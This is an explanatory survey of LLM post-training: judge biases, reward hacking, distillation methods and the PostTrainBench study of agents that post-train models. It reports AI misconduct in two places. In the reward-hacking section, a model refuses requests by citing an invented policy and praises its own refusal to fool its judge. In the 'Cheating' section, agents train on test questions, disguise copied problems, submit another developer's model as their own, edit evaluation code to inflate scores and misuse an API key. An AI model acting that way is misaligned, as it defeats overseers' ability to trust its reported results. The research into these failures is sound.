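Every judge was too lenient more often than too strict, and the weakest was hardly ever too strict. Leniency is worse for training, because a model can learn to repeat whatever got undeserved credit.

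Judges that compare two answers often favour the one in a particular position. Developers can test for this by showing the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, though this doubles the number of judge runs. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, its verdict reflects only the position, and the developer can discard the pair or count it as a tie.

To test whether the grader favors longer answers, the developer adds repetitive sentences to answers that already have a score and has them graded again. The scores should stay the same or fall. Yang and colleagues describe a persistent tendency for judges to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing.

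A developer can test the judge on answers known to be wrong. For example, changing 17:25 to 17:35 in an otherwise excellent answer shows whether the judge checks the result or only the presentation. This test directly measures f, the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. To be 95% confident that f is below 0.5%, a developer needs to test about 600 wrong answers and have the judge reject them all. The set should include deliberate attempts to fool the judge, such as a wrong answer with a statement that it is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adding training examples for the judge can reduce its false passes.

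A rubric written by another model needs the same test. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two cases in which a poor answer received full reward under a rubric that a model had written directly from the question.

### Preference for its own output

A judge may also favour its own answers. This matters most when the same model writes and grades the answers, as in DeepSeek's recipe. Yang and colleagues cite evidence from Panickssery and colleagues that models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it.

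The effect is hard to measure, because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Yang and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only answers of equal quality. Two other models used a ten-point scale to grade 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and a pair counted as equal if the average grades were within 0.25 points. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not involve its own answers. They excluded judges that picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with an obvious gap, since a judge that chooses at random would appear unbiased.

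More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more so. Asking for a separate comparison on each aspect of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, cut the bias by 31.5% on average. The weak point is that equal quality is defined by the judgments of two models, whose rankings of the answers were only moderately correlated (0.66). When three experts sorted a set of cases chosen to be close, they agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time.

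*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that much of the apparent self-preference comes from judging problems the model cannot solve. A judge that cannot solve a problem cannot reliably pick the right answer, and its mistakes can look like favouritism when one of the answers is its own. Using other models of matched ability as the baseline reduced measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems by almost 99% on average. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Some of the bias is therefore real, but a raw count of how often a judge picks its own answer greatly overstates it. Using a judge from another developer's family of models is a sensible precaution, though it may share other biases with the model in training.

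### How a model learns to exploit its judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias part. No model has to intend this. The algorithm in most of these experiments, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

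advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose eight answers are equally mediocre and seven get a 4, but the eighth gets a 6 because it ends with praise for its own thoroughness. Its advantage is about +2.6, and the others get −0.4. The next group is likely to contain more self-praise, and after enough rounds every answer contains it.

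The standard way to detect this is to plot the score from the judge used in training alongside the score from a better judge that plays no part in training. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the better judge and trained three models of 4 to 8 billion weights against smaller judges. When the smaller judges graded without reasoning, most of the models eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from those judges. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first, then fell. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model and rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent it either.

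With judges that reasoned, both curves went up. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a trick was raising the scores. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B refused, citing "platform policy". It then added a line marking the end of the response, an assessment that praised the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. It did the same in more than 100 examples that the researchers checked. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but it kept giving these answers high scores.

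GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also rated the model highly. As a judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a popular public benchmark, it gave the model 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second judge exposes exploitation only if the same trick doesn't fool it too. Here, reading a few dozen answers would have been a better test than either judge's score curve.

A small judge's agreement with the better judge before training did not predict any of these results. One small judge with an agreement of 85.9 led to rising scores from gpt-oss-120b, while another with an agreement of 86.0, trained without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, led to falling scores.

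Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation criterion by criterion. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical and science questions and compared its judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model's score peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

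The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of a criterion. If the rubric for the train question asked the answer to count to 15:00 and then add the remaining time, an answer that only did the first would still get the credit.
- The judge assumed something that the answer had left unstated.
- The answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

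The proportions hardly changed during training or between judges. That could make these errors easier to look for, since a developer knows in advance which kinds of wrong answer to put in the test set.

### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy is a stronger judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o-mini, undeserved credits fell to about a seventh. They stayed between 15% and 28% of new credits, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score kept rising to the end. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the figures could easily change in a repeat. The invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments fooled this same model, gpt-oss-120b, so a judge that works in one training run can fail in another.

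Stopping early is cheaper. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for it that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated

Δ = average of [ log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric) ]

per token. When Δ is close to zero, the model already writes without the rubric much as it would with it. Within each run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. The score from GPT-4o-mini was still at or near its highest when training ended, so it gave no reason to stop.

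Neither remedy corrects a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The judgments made without the rubric also came from models, but longer answers with more false claims are hard to defend as an improvement.

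The likely cause is what rubrics reward. In the set that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. After training, answers met 42.5% of the content criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share of the checks they passed fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer might be false or bloated. The sample rubric-writing instructions in Lambert's lecture have the same slant, with up to 5 points for an essential fact and a penalty of 1 or 2 for a common mistake.

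Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more negative criteria, changing the weights or updating the rubric during training, but they did not test these changes. If a program can check part of an answer, a developer can also run that check first and have the judge grade only the answers that pass. For the train question, the program would reject "16:85" before the judge could reward the answer's clear explanation.

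## Training a student model on a teacher model

A judge gives a whole answer one score, which doesn't show which step went wrong, whereas a teacher model can supply a signal for every token. Developers have long used large teachers to train smaller students, and still do. But Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers in the leading recipes of 2026 are usually the same size as the student and better in only one domain.

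### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the simplest procedure, the teacher writes complete answers and the developer fine-tunes the student to imitate them. The developer needs only the text, so the teacher can be a closed model that its owner sells access to. DeepSeek used this procedure to train smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible token at each position in those answers.

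The weakness is that the student practises only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. If it writes that 14:35 to 15:00 is 35 minutes, it may never have seen an answer that recovers from such an error. In his lecture, Lambert cites a result from research on imitation. If a learner errs at a rate of ε per step on the expert's examples, its total error over L steps can grow as εL². If the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, the total grows only as εL. Doubling the length of an answer could quadruple the total error in the first case and double it in the second. Lambert calls this more of an analogy for language models, because the theorem concerns actions that are either right or wrong.

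In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token by calculating how probable it was, given everything before it. Developers choose this method when they have the weights of both models and want faster progress than reinforcement learning offers. According to Hugging Face, the Qwen3 report says the method produced better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the GPU hours. The two models normally have to divide text into the same tokens, so the method suits models from one family, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends it to models from different families.

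On-policy distillation is poor at adding facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students' accuracy on a new procedure rose from near zero to above 95%, but it never passed about 30% when the answers depended on facts the student lacked. The teacher also becomes less helpful as a bad answer gets longer. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), which studied reasoning in several languages, found that the longer the student's text, the less often the teacher could reach the right answer from it.

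Self-distillation needs no separate teacher, so it is useful to a developer that has no stronger model to learn from. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used it to train Composer 2.5. A judge model searches records of the agent's work for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model with the hint then acts as the teacher for the same model without the hint, until the model behaves correctly on its own. An earlier checkpoint can also be the teacher. Zhipu trained GLM-5 in several stages of reinforcement learning, each of which weakened skills from the stage before. A final round of distillation from earlier checkpoints recovered those skills.

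### The loss for on-policy distillation

The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position in the student's own answer. The usual measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v after the same text, it is

D(S‖T) = Σ S(v) log( S(v) / T(v) )

summed over every token in the vocabulary. Training averages this over all positions in the answers that the student has just written, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

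Suppose that the student has written "From 14:35 to 15:00 is" and that only two tokens can follow, "25" and "35". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student 0.6 and 0.4. The reverse divergence is

0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The forward divergence swaps the two models:

0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.23 nats

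Both are zero only when the models agree exactly. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers amounts to minimising the forward version.

Many developers skip the sum and use only the token the student wrote. They give it an advantage of log T − log S and train as they would with any other reward. In the example, "25" gets log(0.9/0.6) = +0.41 and "35" gets log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. The student writes "25" 60% of the time, so the average is −0.31, which is the negative of the reverse divergence.

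This shortcut is right on average but noisy. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek says that the shortcut often makes training unstable, and uses the full sum instead. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Xiaomi and Peking University, found the shortcut at least as good as a loss based on the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, provided that the teacher and student were similar. Developers also limit the size of the penalties. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the advantage is −11.5. Ma and colleagues limited this to −5. In the second stage of distillation for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA smoothed the teacher's probabilities so that no penalty went below about −0.22.

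The choice between reverse and forward divergence matters most when the student cannot match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to open its explanation of the train question with "First" or "Start", and hardly ever writes "Exercise", which would begin another worksheet question.

| | "First" | "Start" | "Exercise" | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
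| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Broad student | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.18 | 0.46 |

The narrow student has the lower reverse divergence, even though it has almost lost one good opening, and it rarely writes the bad one. The broad student starts another exercise 40% of the time but has the lower forward divergence. Minimising reverse divergence therefore tends to make a student more reliable and less varied.

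*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) measured both effects. When a student was trained on the first 128 tokens of each answer with a Qwen3-4B teacher, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 42.65% with the reverse divergence and 34.31% with the forward one. But the reverse divergence reduced the variety of answers, and the forward one gave a more reliable starting point for later reinforcement learning, which depends on trying different things. The loss of variety matters less when distillation is the last stage of training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* treats the reduced variety as an advantage, while *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a model for engineering work, uses a forward divergence.

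### Many specialists, one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation starts from one fine-tuned checkpoint. The developer makes several copies and trains each with reinforcement learning in its own domain, such as mathematics or web search. These copies become the teachers, and the original checkpoint becomes the student. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's domain scores every token. Because each teacher is trained separately, a failed run in one domain does not force the others to restart.

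Developers divide the domains very differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses one teacher for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Micius-Flash has four teachers and *Motif 3* (2026) has seven. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine, according to research notes titled *Kimi K3*, each covering a combination of domain and amount of reasoning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has more than ten. Extra teachers add little computation to scoring, because only one teacher scores each answer.

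A student model that learns from specialist teachers can get worse at skills that none of them covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes how NVIDIA addressed this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for those skills. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA distilled in two stages. After the first stage, it stopped using the agent and reasoning teachers and used the student's first-stage checkpoint to preserve agent and reasoning skills.

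Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores from before and after the distillation. The table shows seven of its twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
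| Tau2-Bench (using tools to serve customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student improved on every benchmark that had a separate teacher, and usually ended up close to that teacher. The exception was web search, where it closed less than a third of the gap. Its creative writing got worse, even though the student was its own teacher there.

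These scores do not show whether another method would have done as well. Ma and colleagues tested this question on an open model with 30 billion weights, in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On their scale, 0 is the student's starting score and 1 is the score of the specialist in each domain.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |
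| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |

The lead over joint reinforcement learning is modest. The mathematics specialist started only about 9 percentage points ahead of the student, so a 1-point difference in mathematics changes that domain's score by 0.11.

The teachers also had to be closely related to the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model, the divergence at the start of training was about five times as high. The student scored 51.6% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 65.3% when it learned from its own specialist and 54.5% before any distillation. With the loss based on 64 tokens, the score fell to 0.4%. The outside model assigned low probability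 to the student's usual way of writing, so most of the training signal was negative. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to its value in on-policy distillation, as it was for fine-tuning data.

### A dispute over the cost

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), from Apple and Duke University, argue in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that much of the reported advantage comes from badly tuned comparisons. (Their title uses "self-distillation" more broadly, for any student and teachers that started from the same checkpoint.) They compared four methods on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Separate tuning matters because the best learning rate for fine-tuning was about five times the best rate for on-policy distillation, and the choice of rate alone changed fine-tuning's validation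 score by up to 11.3 points.

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight student model on its teachers' correct answers recovered 98% of the teachers' gains on a mix of mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and 99% on three agent tasks. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation recovered the same percentages but used 383 GPU-hours on the mix, compared with 26 for fine-tuning, and 416 on the agent tasks, compared with 18. Nearly all of the extra time was spent generating the student's text. These figures leave out the compute used to generate the teachers' answers, which a developer can generate once and reuse in many runs.

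Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten fine-tuning by 5.5 to 34.3 points. With better tuning and only correct teacher answers, the leads shrank to between 0.1 and 2.8 points.

The one clear benefit of on-policy distillation was that it harmed the student's other skills less than fine-tuning did when the teachers were larger than the student. With 8-billion-weight teachers and a 1.7-billion-weight student, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell by 3.3 points after on-policy distillation and by 14.8 points after fine-tuning. However, on-policy distillation recovered 73% of the teachers' gains on the agent tasks, while fine-tuning recovered 99%.

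A developer can also combine specialists without any distillation, by adding together the changes that each one's training made to the shared starting weights:

merged weights = starting weights + Σ c × (specialist's weights − starting weights)

where c sets how much each specialist contributes. The calculation takes minutes. In Xie and colleagues' tests, merging recovered 99% of the specialists' gains in the 8-billion-weight model but 87% in the smallest one. It is sensitive to c. Ma and colleagues got 0.86 on their scale from a weighted sum of this kind and only 0.33 from a plain average. Merging can also give distillation a better start. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, it closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before distillation began. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, warn that the starting model with the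 best benchmark scores is not reliably the one that distils best.

Ma and colleagues work with the company that introduced the method, and Xie and colleagues question how carefully earlier studies tuned the alternatives. But Xie and colleagues tested only small models. Their agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website, were also simpler than the real software repairs in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where fine-tuning closed only 65% of the gap. A team with a small model should probably try fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings first. For models with hundreds of billions of weights, it is unclear which method works better, and developers make different choices. Microsoft fine-tuned MAI-Thinking-1 on specialists' answers, as StepFun did with Step 3.5 Flash.

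### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so it doesn't reward the student for doing better than the teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) shows this limit on four kinds of puzzle, where ordinary multi-teacher distillation quickly approached the specialist teachers' average performance and then stopped improving.

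MiMo-V2-Flash did pass its best teacher on several benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 1.8 points on those with a separate teacher. Xiaomi, however, did not rely on distillation alone. By default it added a second term to the advantage:

advantage = log T − log S + α × (advantage from the outcome reward)

When outcome rewards are added to distillation, a correct answer to a training question can earn credit even if the teacher would have been unlikely to write it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) says that MiMo-V2.5 adds these rewards so that no single teacher limits how good the student can get. Motif 3's developers switched off outcome rewards during distillation, so their student learned only from its specialist teachers.

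An outside check can add to what teachers provide. In the puzzle experiments, a method that combined the specialists' guidance with a program's check of each answer averaged 58.8, which was 14.1 points above the specialists and 11.1 above joint reinforcement learning. The teachers in this paper were weaker than the students, so the students had more room to surpass them than most would.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes another approach, called reward extrapolation, which trains the student to change in the same direction that reinforcement learning changed the teacher, but further. In a test on students with 4 billion weights, only this method produced a student that consistently beat all of its domain teachers.

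A developer can also train new specialists from the finished student and distil again. Ma and colleagues did this for mathematics and instruction following. The new specialists averaged 1.03 on the researchers' scale, and the student rose from 0.94 to 0.99. After two rounds, the student still scored slightly below the original specialists on average, but it combined their separate abilities in one model.

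### What open models gain from closed ones

A company that wants to learn from a competitor's closed model usually cannot use on-policy distillation, because it lacks the teacher's probabilities and often uses a different tokenizer. It has to fine-tune on finished answers. (A later section covers accusations that companies have done this without permission, and ways to detect it.)

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert estimates that the gain from distillation is real but shrinking, though he gives no figure. In his account, closed models' outputs help mostly at the start of post-training, when perhaps a million examples introduce a way of reasoning. The long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He expects the largest benefit when a developer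 enters a new domain, and gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example. On that benchmark, closed models scored substantially higher than the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, but so did the open model GLM-5.2.

Lambert was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who, by Lambert's account, had argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert objects that using the strongest closed models to grade so many answers would cost too much and help too little. He acknowledges that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of using its models in roughly this way, but he thinks there were too few samples to have a substantial effect. He also points out that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came too early to have learned much from Anthropic's Fable 5.

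Lambert's point about timing is convincing for Fable 5, but it does not rule out earlier closed models. The rest of his case is an informed inference from published recipes, which may omit any use of a competitor's outputs. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without those outputs and compare the results after all later stages. Lambert also argues that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. The OpenThoughts experiments support this, since their best teacher was QwQ-32B, whose weights anyone can download.

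## Giving an agent the training run

In the training described so far, engineers chose the data and settings, started each run and decided when to stop. A developer can hand these tasks to an agent by giving it a base model, a target and a budget. The agent works through a command line, much as an engineer would.

### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench*, published in March 2026, includes a condensed record of one such run. Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, received the base version of Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights. Claude had ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU), to raise the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

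The agent wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked the clock and the processor, and ran the untrained model on 20 of the problems. The model solved none. The agent then searched the web for a public set of coding exercises and wrote a fine-tuning script that discarded any exercise defining any of more than 70 functions from the test.

The agent's first training run was too long for its ten-hour budget. The agent set it to go through 203,178 examples twice, which would have taken almost 15 hours. The run hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. An engineer watching the progress display would probably have noticed early on that the run would exceed the budget.

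With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and one pass. This run finished, but the evaluation program could not load the result. The agent worked out that the program needed a settings file missing from the trained model's folder, because Gemma 3 also handles images. It copied the file from the original model, and the trained model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. A final run with two passes over 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, and the agent submitted that model. The job took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and the calls to Claude cost $4.62.

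*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 69.5% for Google's own post-trained version of the same model, so the agent got a little over halfway to that score. Most of its work was ordinary engineering. It used standard fine-tuning on somebody else's data, and the hard part was getting the pieces to work together before time ran out.

### Results on the full benchmark

*PostTrainBench* pairs four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven tests, which gives each agent 28 pairings to attempt. The agent gets internet access and a script that runs the test, but no starter code, data or settings. It may not train on the test's questions, alter the evaluation script or start from any model other than the one it received. The leading agents attempted each pairing three times, and the others attempted each once.

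Post-training moves some tests much further than others, so the team weighted them. The weight of test i is

wᵢ = [ 1 / (officialᵢ − baseᵢ) ] / Σⱼ [ 1 / (officialⱼ − baseⱼ) ]

where "base" is the average score of the four untrained models and "official" is the average of the versions that their developers post-trained. Take two of the tests. On AIME 2025, the mathematics competition, the gap is 29.2 − 1.7 = 27.5. On BFCL, a test of function calling (writing a correctly formed request to a piece of software), it is 85.0 − 1.5 = 83.5. If these were the only two tests, the weights would be

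AIME: (1/27.5) / (1/27.5 + 1/83.5) = 0.75

BFCL: (1/83.5) / (1/27.5 + 1/83.5) = 0.25

The best agent scored 5.0 on the first test and 75.9 on the second. Its weighted average on these two tests alone would be about 23, whereas a plain average would be about 40. When all seven tests are included, the first test has a weight of 0.23 and the second has a weight of 0.07.

Under this formula, closing the whole gap on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the total, so the total is the average share of the gap that an agent closed. The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6.

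| Test | Untrained | Untrained, shown a few examples | Best agent | Official | Share of gap closed by best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
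| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench, easy part (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

The team got the 18.1% in the third column without any training, by putting a few solved examples in the prompt and leaving out the chat formatting that base models have not learned to handle. This raised the score by 10.6 points, compared with 15.7 for the best agent, which had up to ten hours per run. Much of the untrained models' low score must therefore come from answering in the wrong form. The clearest example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which the untrained models scored 8.5%, although guessing would give 25%.

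The best agent's 5.1-point lead over models prompted with a few examples comes entirely from function calling, which contributes 5.5 points. On the other six tests taken together, the agent did slightly worse than the prompted models. A trained model does have the practical advantage of not needing examples each time. The team expects agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. It thinks approaching 51.1% will probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

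Opus 4.6's first place is also uncertain. Its score varied by 1.8 points between runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6%) and GPT-5.2 (21.4%) were close behind. The improvement over time is clearer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%.

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents spent most of their effort changing the data and settings, and Opus 4.6 often wrote three to eight versions of its training script for one task.

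Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, although agents that worked longer tended to score higher. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own command-line tool but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source tool that works with many models.

### Why agents can win on function calling

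In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scores 67%. In another, an agent raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's official version. *PostTrainBench* highlights one other case where an agent beat the official version, by 33% to 31% on GPQA.

Function calling suits a short training run. The part of BFCL that the benchmark uses requires a single call with the right function name and exact argument values. A model of this size can usually work out what the user wants but has not learned the required format, and public datasets contain many examples of it. Competition mathematics requires long chains of correct reasoning, which a model doesn't acquire by learning the answer format.

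The agent also has an easier task than the official developer. Google had to produce one model that converses, reasons, writes code, handles many languages and refuses dangerous requests. The agent is judged on only one test, so it can let all of those abilities get worse. It won where the official model left room for improvement. Yu and colleagues report that the official Qwen3 models already score 94% and 95% on function calling, which leaves little room.

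The 89% was also far above GPT-5.1 Codex Max's average of 30.8% on this test, where its scores varied enormously between runs. Some of its other function-calling runs had trained on the test itself. The team gave such runs the base model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check.

### Cheating

Many agents noted in their reasoning that they must not train on test questions, and some did it anyway. The crudest case was MiniMax M2.5, which loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 wrote HumanEval problems into a script and labelled them synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 did something similar, and in one case made the copying harder to spot by adding a suffix to the function names while keeping the same logic and test cases.

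Other cases are harder to judge. The public copy of BFCL has a portion labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently without realising. Opus 4.6 used a public coding dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed, by number, and generated training examples aimed at those failures.

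Kimi K2.5 cheated in another way. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, it submitted the official post-trained version and explained in the script that its own models had produced only garbage. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, Claude had also downloaded an official model, and OpenAI's Codex agent had edited the evaluation software to inflate its score.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max misused an API key, a password that gives paid access to a company's models. The *PostTrainBench* team had supplied the key because some tests use an OpenAI model as the judge, and its instructions allowed no other use. The misuse was therefore less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests, which describes agents using keys they find. While training a model for creative writing, the agent acknowledged the rule after about two and a half hours. At about hour seven, after several failed runs, it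 used the key to have GPT-4o mini write training examples. The team suspects that the rule had dropped out of the text the agent could take into account.

To detect cheating, the team had another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run. This judge checked whether the training data overlapped with the test and whether the run had used a forbidden model. The team told it to treat unclear cases of overlap as violations. A run that failed either check received the score of the untrained model.

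An audit of the agents added later flagged contaminated data 23 times, across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of those flags in 84 runs, and eight of the 12 were on HumanEval. The team infers that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The team acknowledges that its judge may miss violations or flag innocent runs, but gives no error rate. Neither verdict covers misuse of the API key. The penalty also does little to deter the agents most tempted to cheat, because an agent whose honest attempts have failed will score about the same as the untrained model anyway and loses almost nothing if the judge catches it.

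### Written training skills

Engineers know many things about training that an agent may not think to do. In June 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote some of this knowledge down as a set of instruction files, or skills, which the agent reads as it works. Their system, AutoTrainess, makes the agent repeat a cycle:

1. **Plan.** Name the main problem in the last results, one change to address it, and what would count as success.
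2. **Prepare data.** Look at how the test presents its questions and where it expects the answer, and build training examples in the same form. A validation step can reject either the examples or the whole idea behind them.
3. **Train.** Use one fixed software library, and do a small trial run before a large one.
4. **Evaluate.** Test at least 32 questions, or 5% of the test if that is more, before deciding which of two models is better. Then read 15 randomly chosen answers and say whether each main fault comes from the data, the training or the answer format.
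5. **Log.** Record the settings, the result, the likely cause and the next step.

A small trial run would probably have prevented the failed first run on Gemma-3-4B. The instructions also forbid the agent from stopping when it has no explicit target, which addresses its tendency to finish early.

Yu and colleagues ran the benchmark on an H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip than the H100. GPT-5.4's score in OpenAI's tool rose from 23.2% without the skills to 26.9% with them. Its score in OpenCode rose from 19.7% to 23.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

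With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's tool, two tests accounted for about 3.4 of the 3.7 points gained, after weighting. Function calling rose from 74.0% to 96.8%, above the official models' 85.0%, and GPQA rose from 21.7% to 29.2%. Programming hardly changed, and competition mathematics fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. The skills seem to have helped mostly on tests where models were still losing marks for the form of their answers.

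To find out which skills mattered, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the seven tests on Qwen3-4B.

| Skills given to GPT-5.4 | Average score on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| All | 32.6 |
| All except data preparation | 29.1 |
| All except logging and planning | 24.1 |
| All except evaluation | 24.0 |
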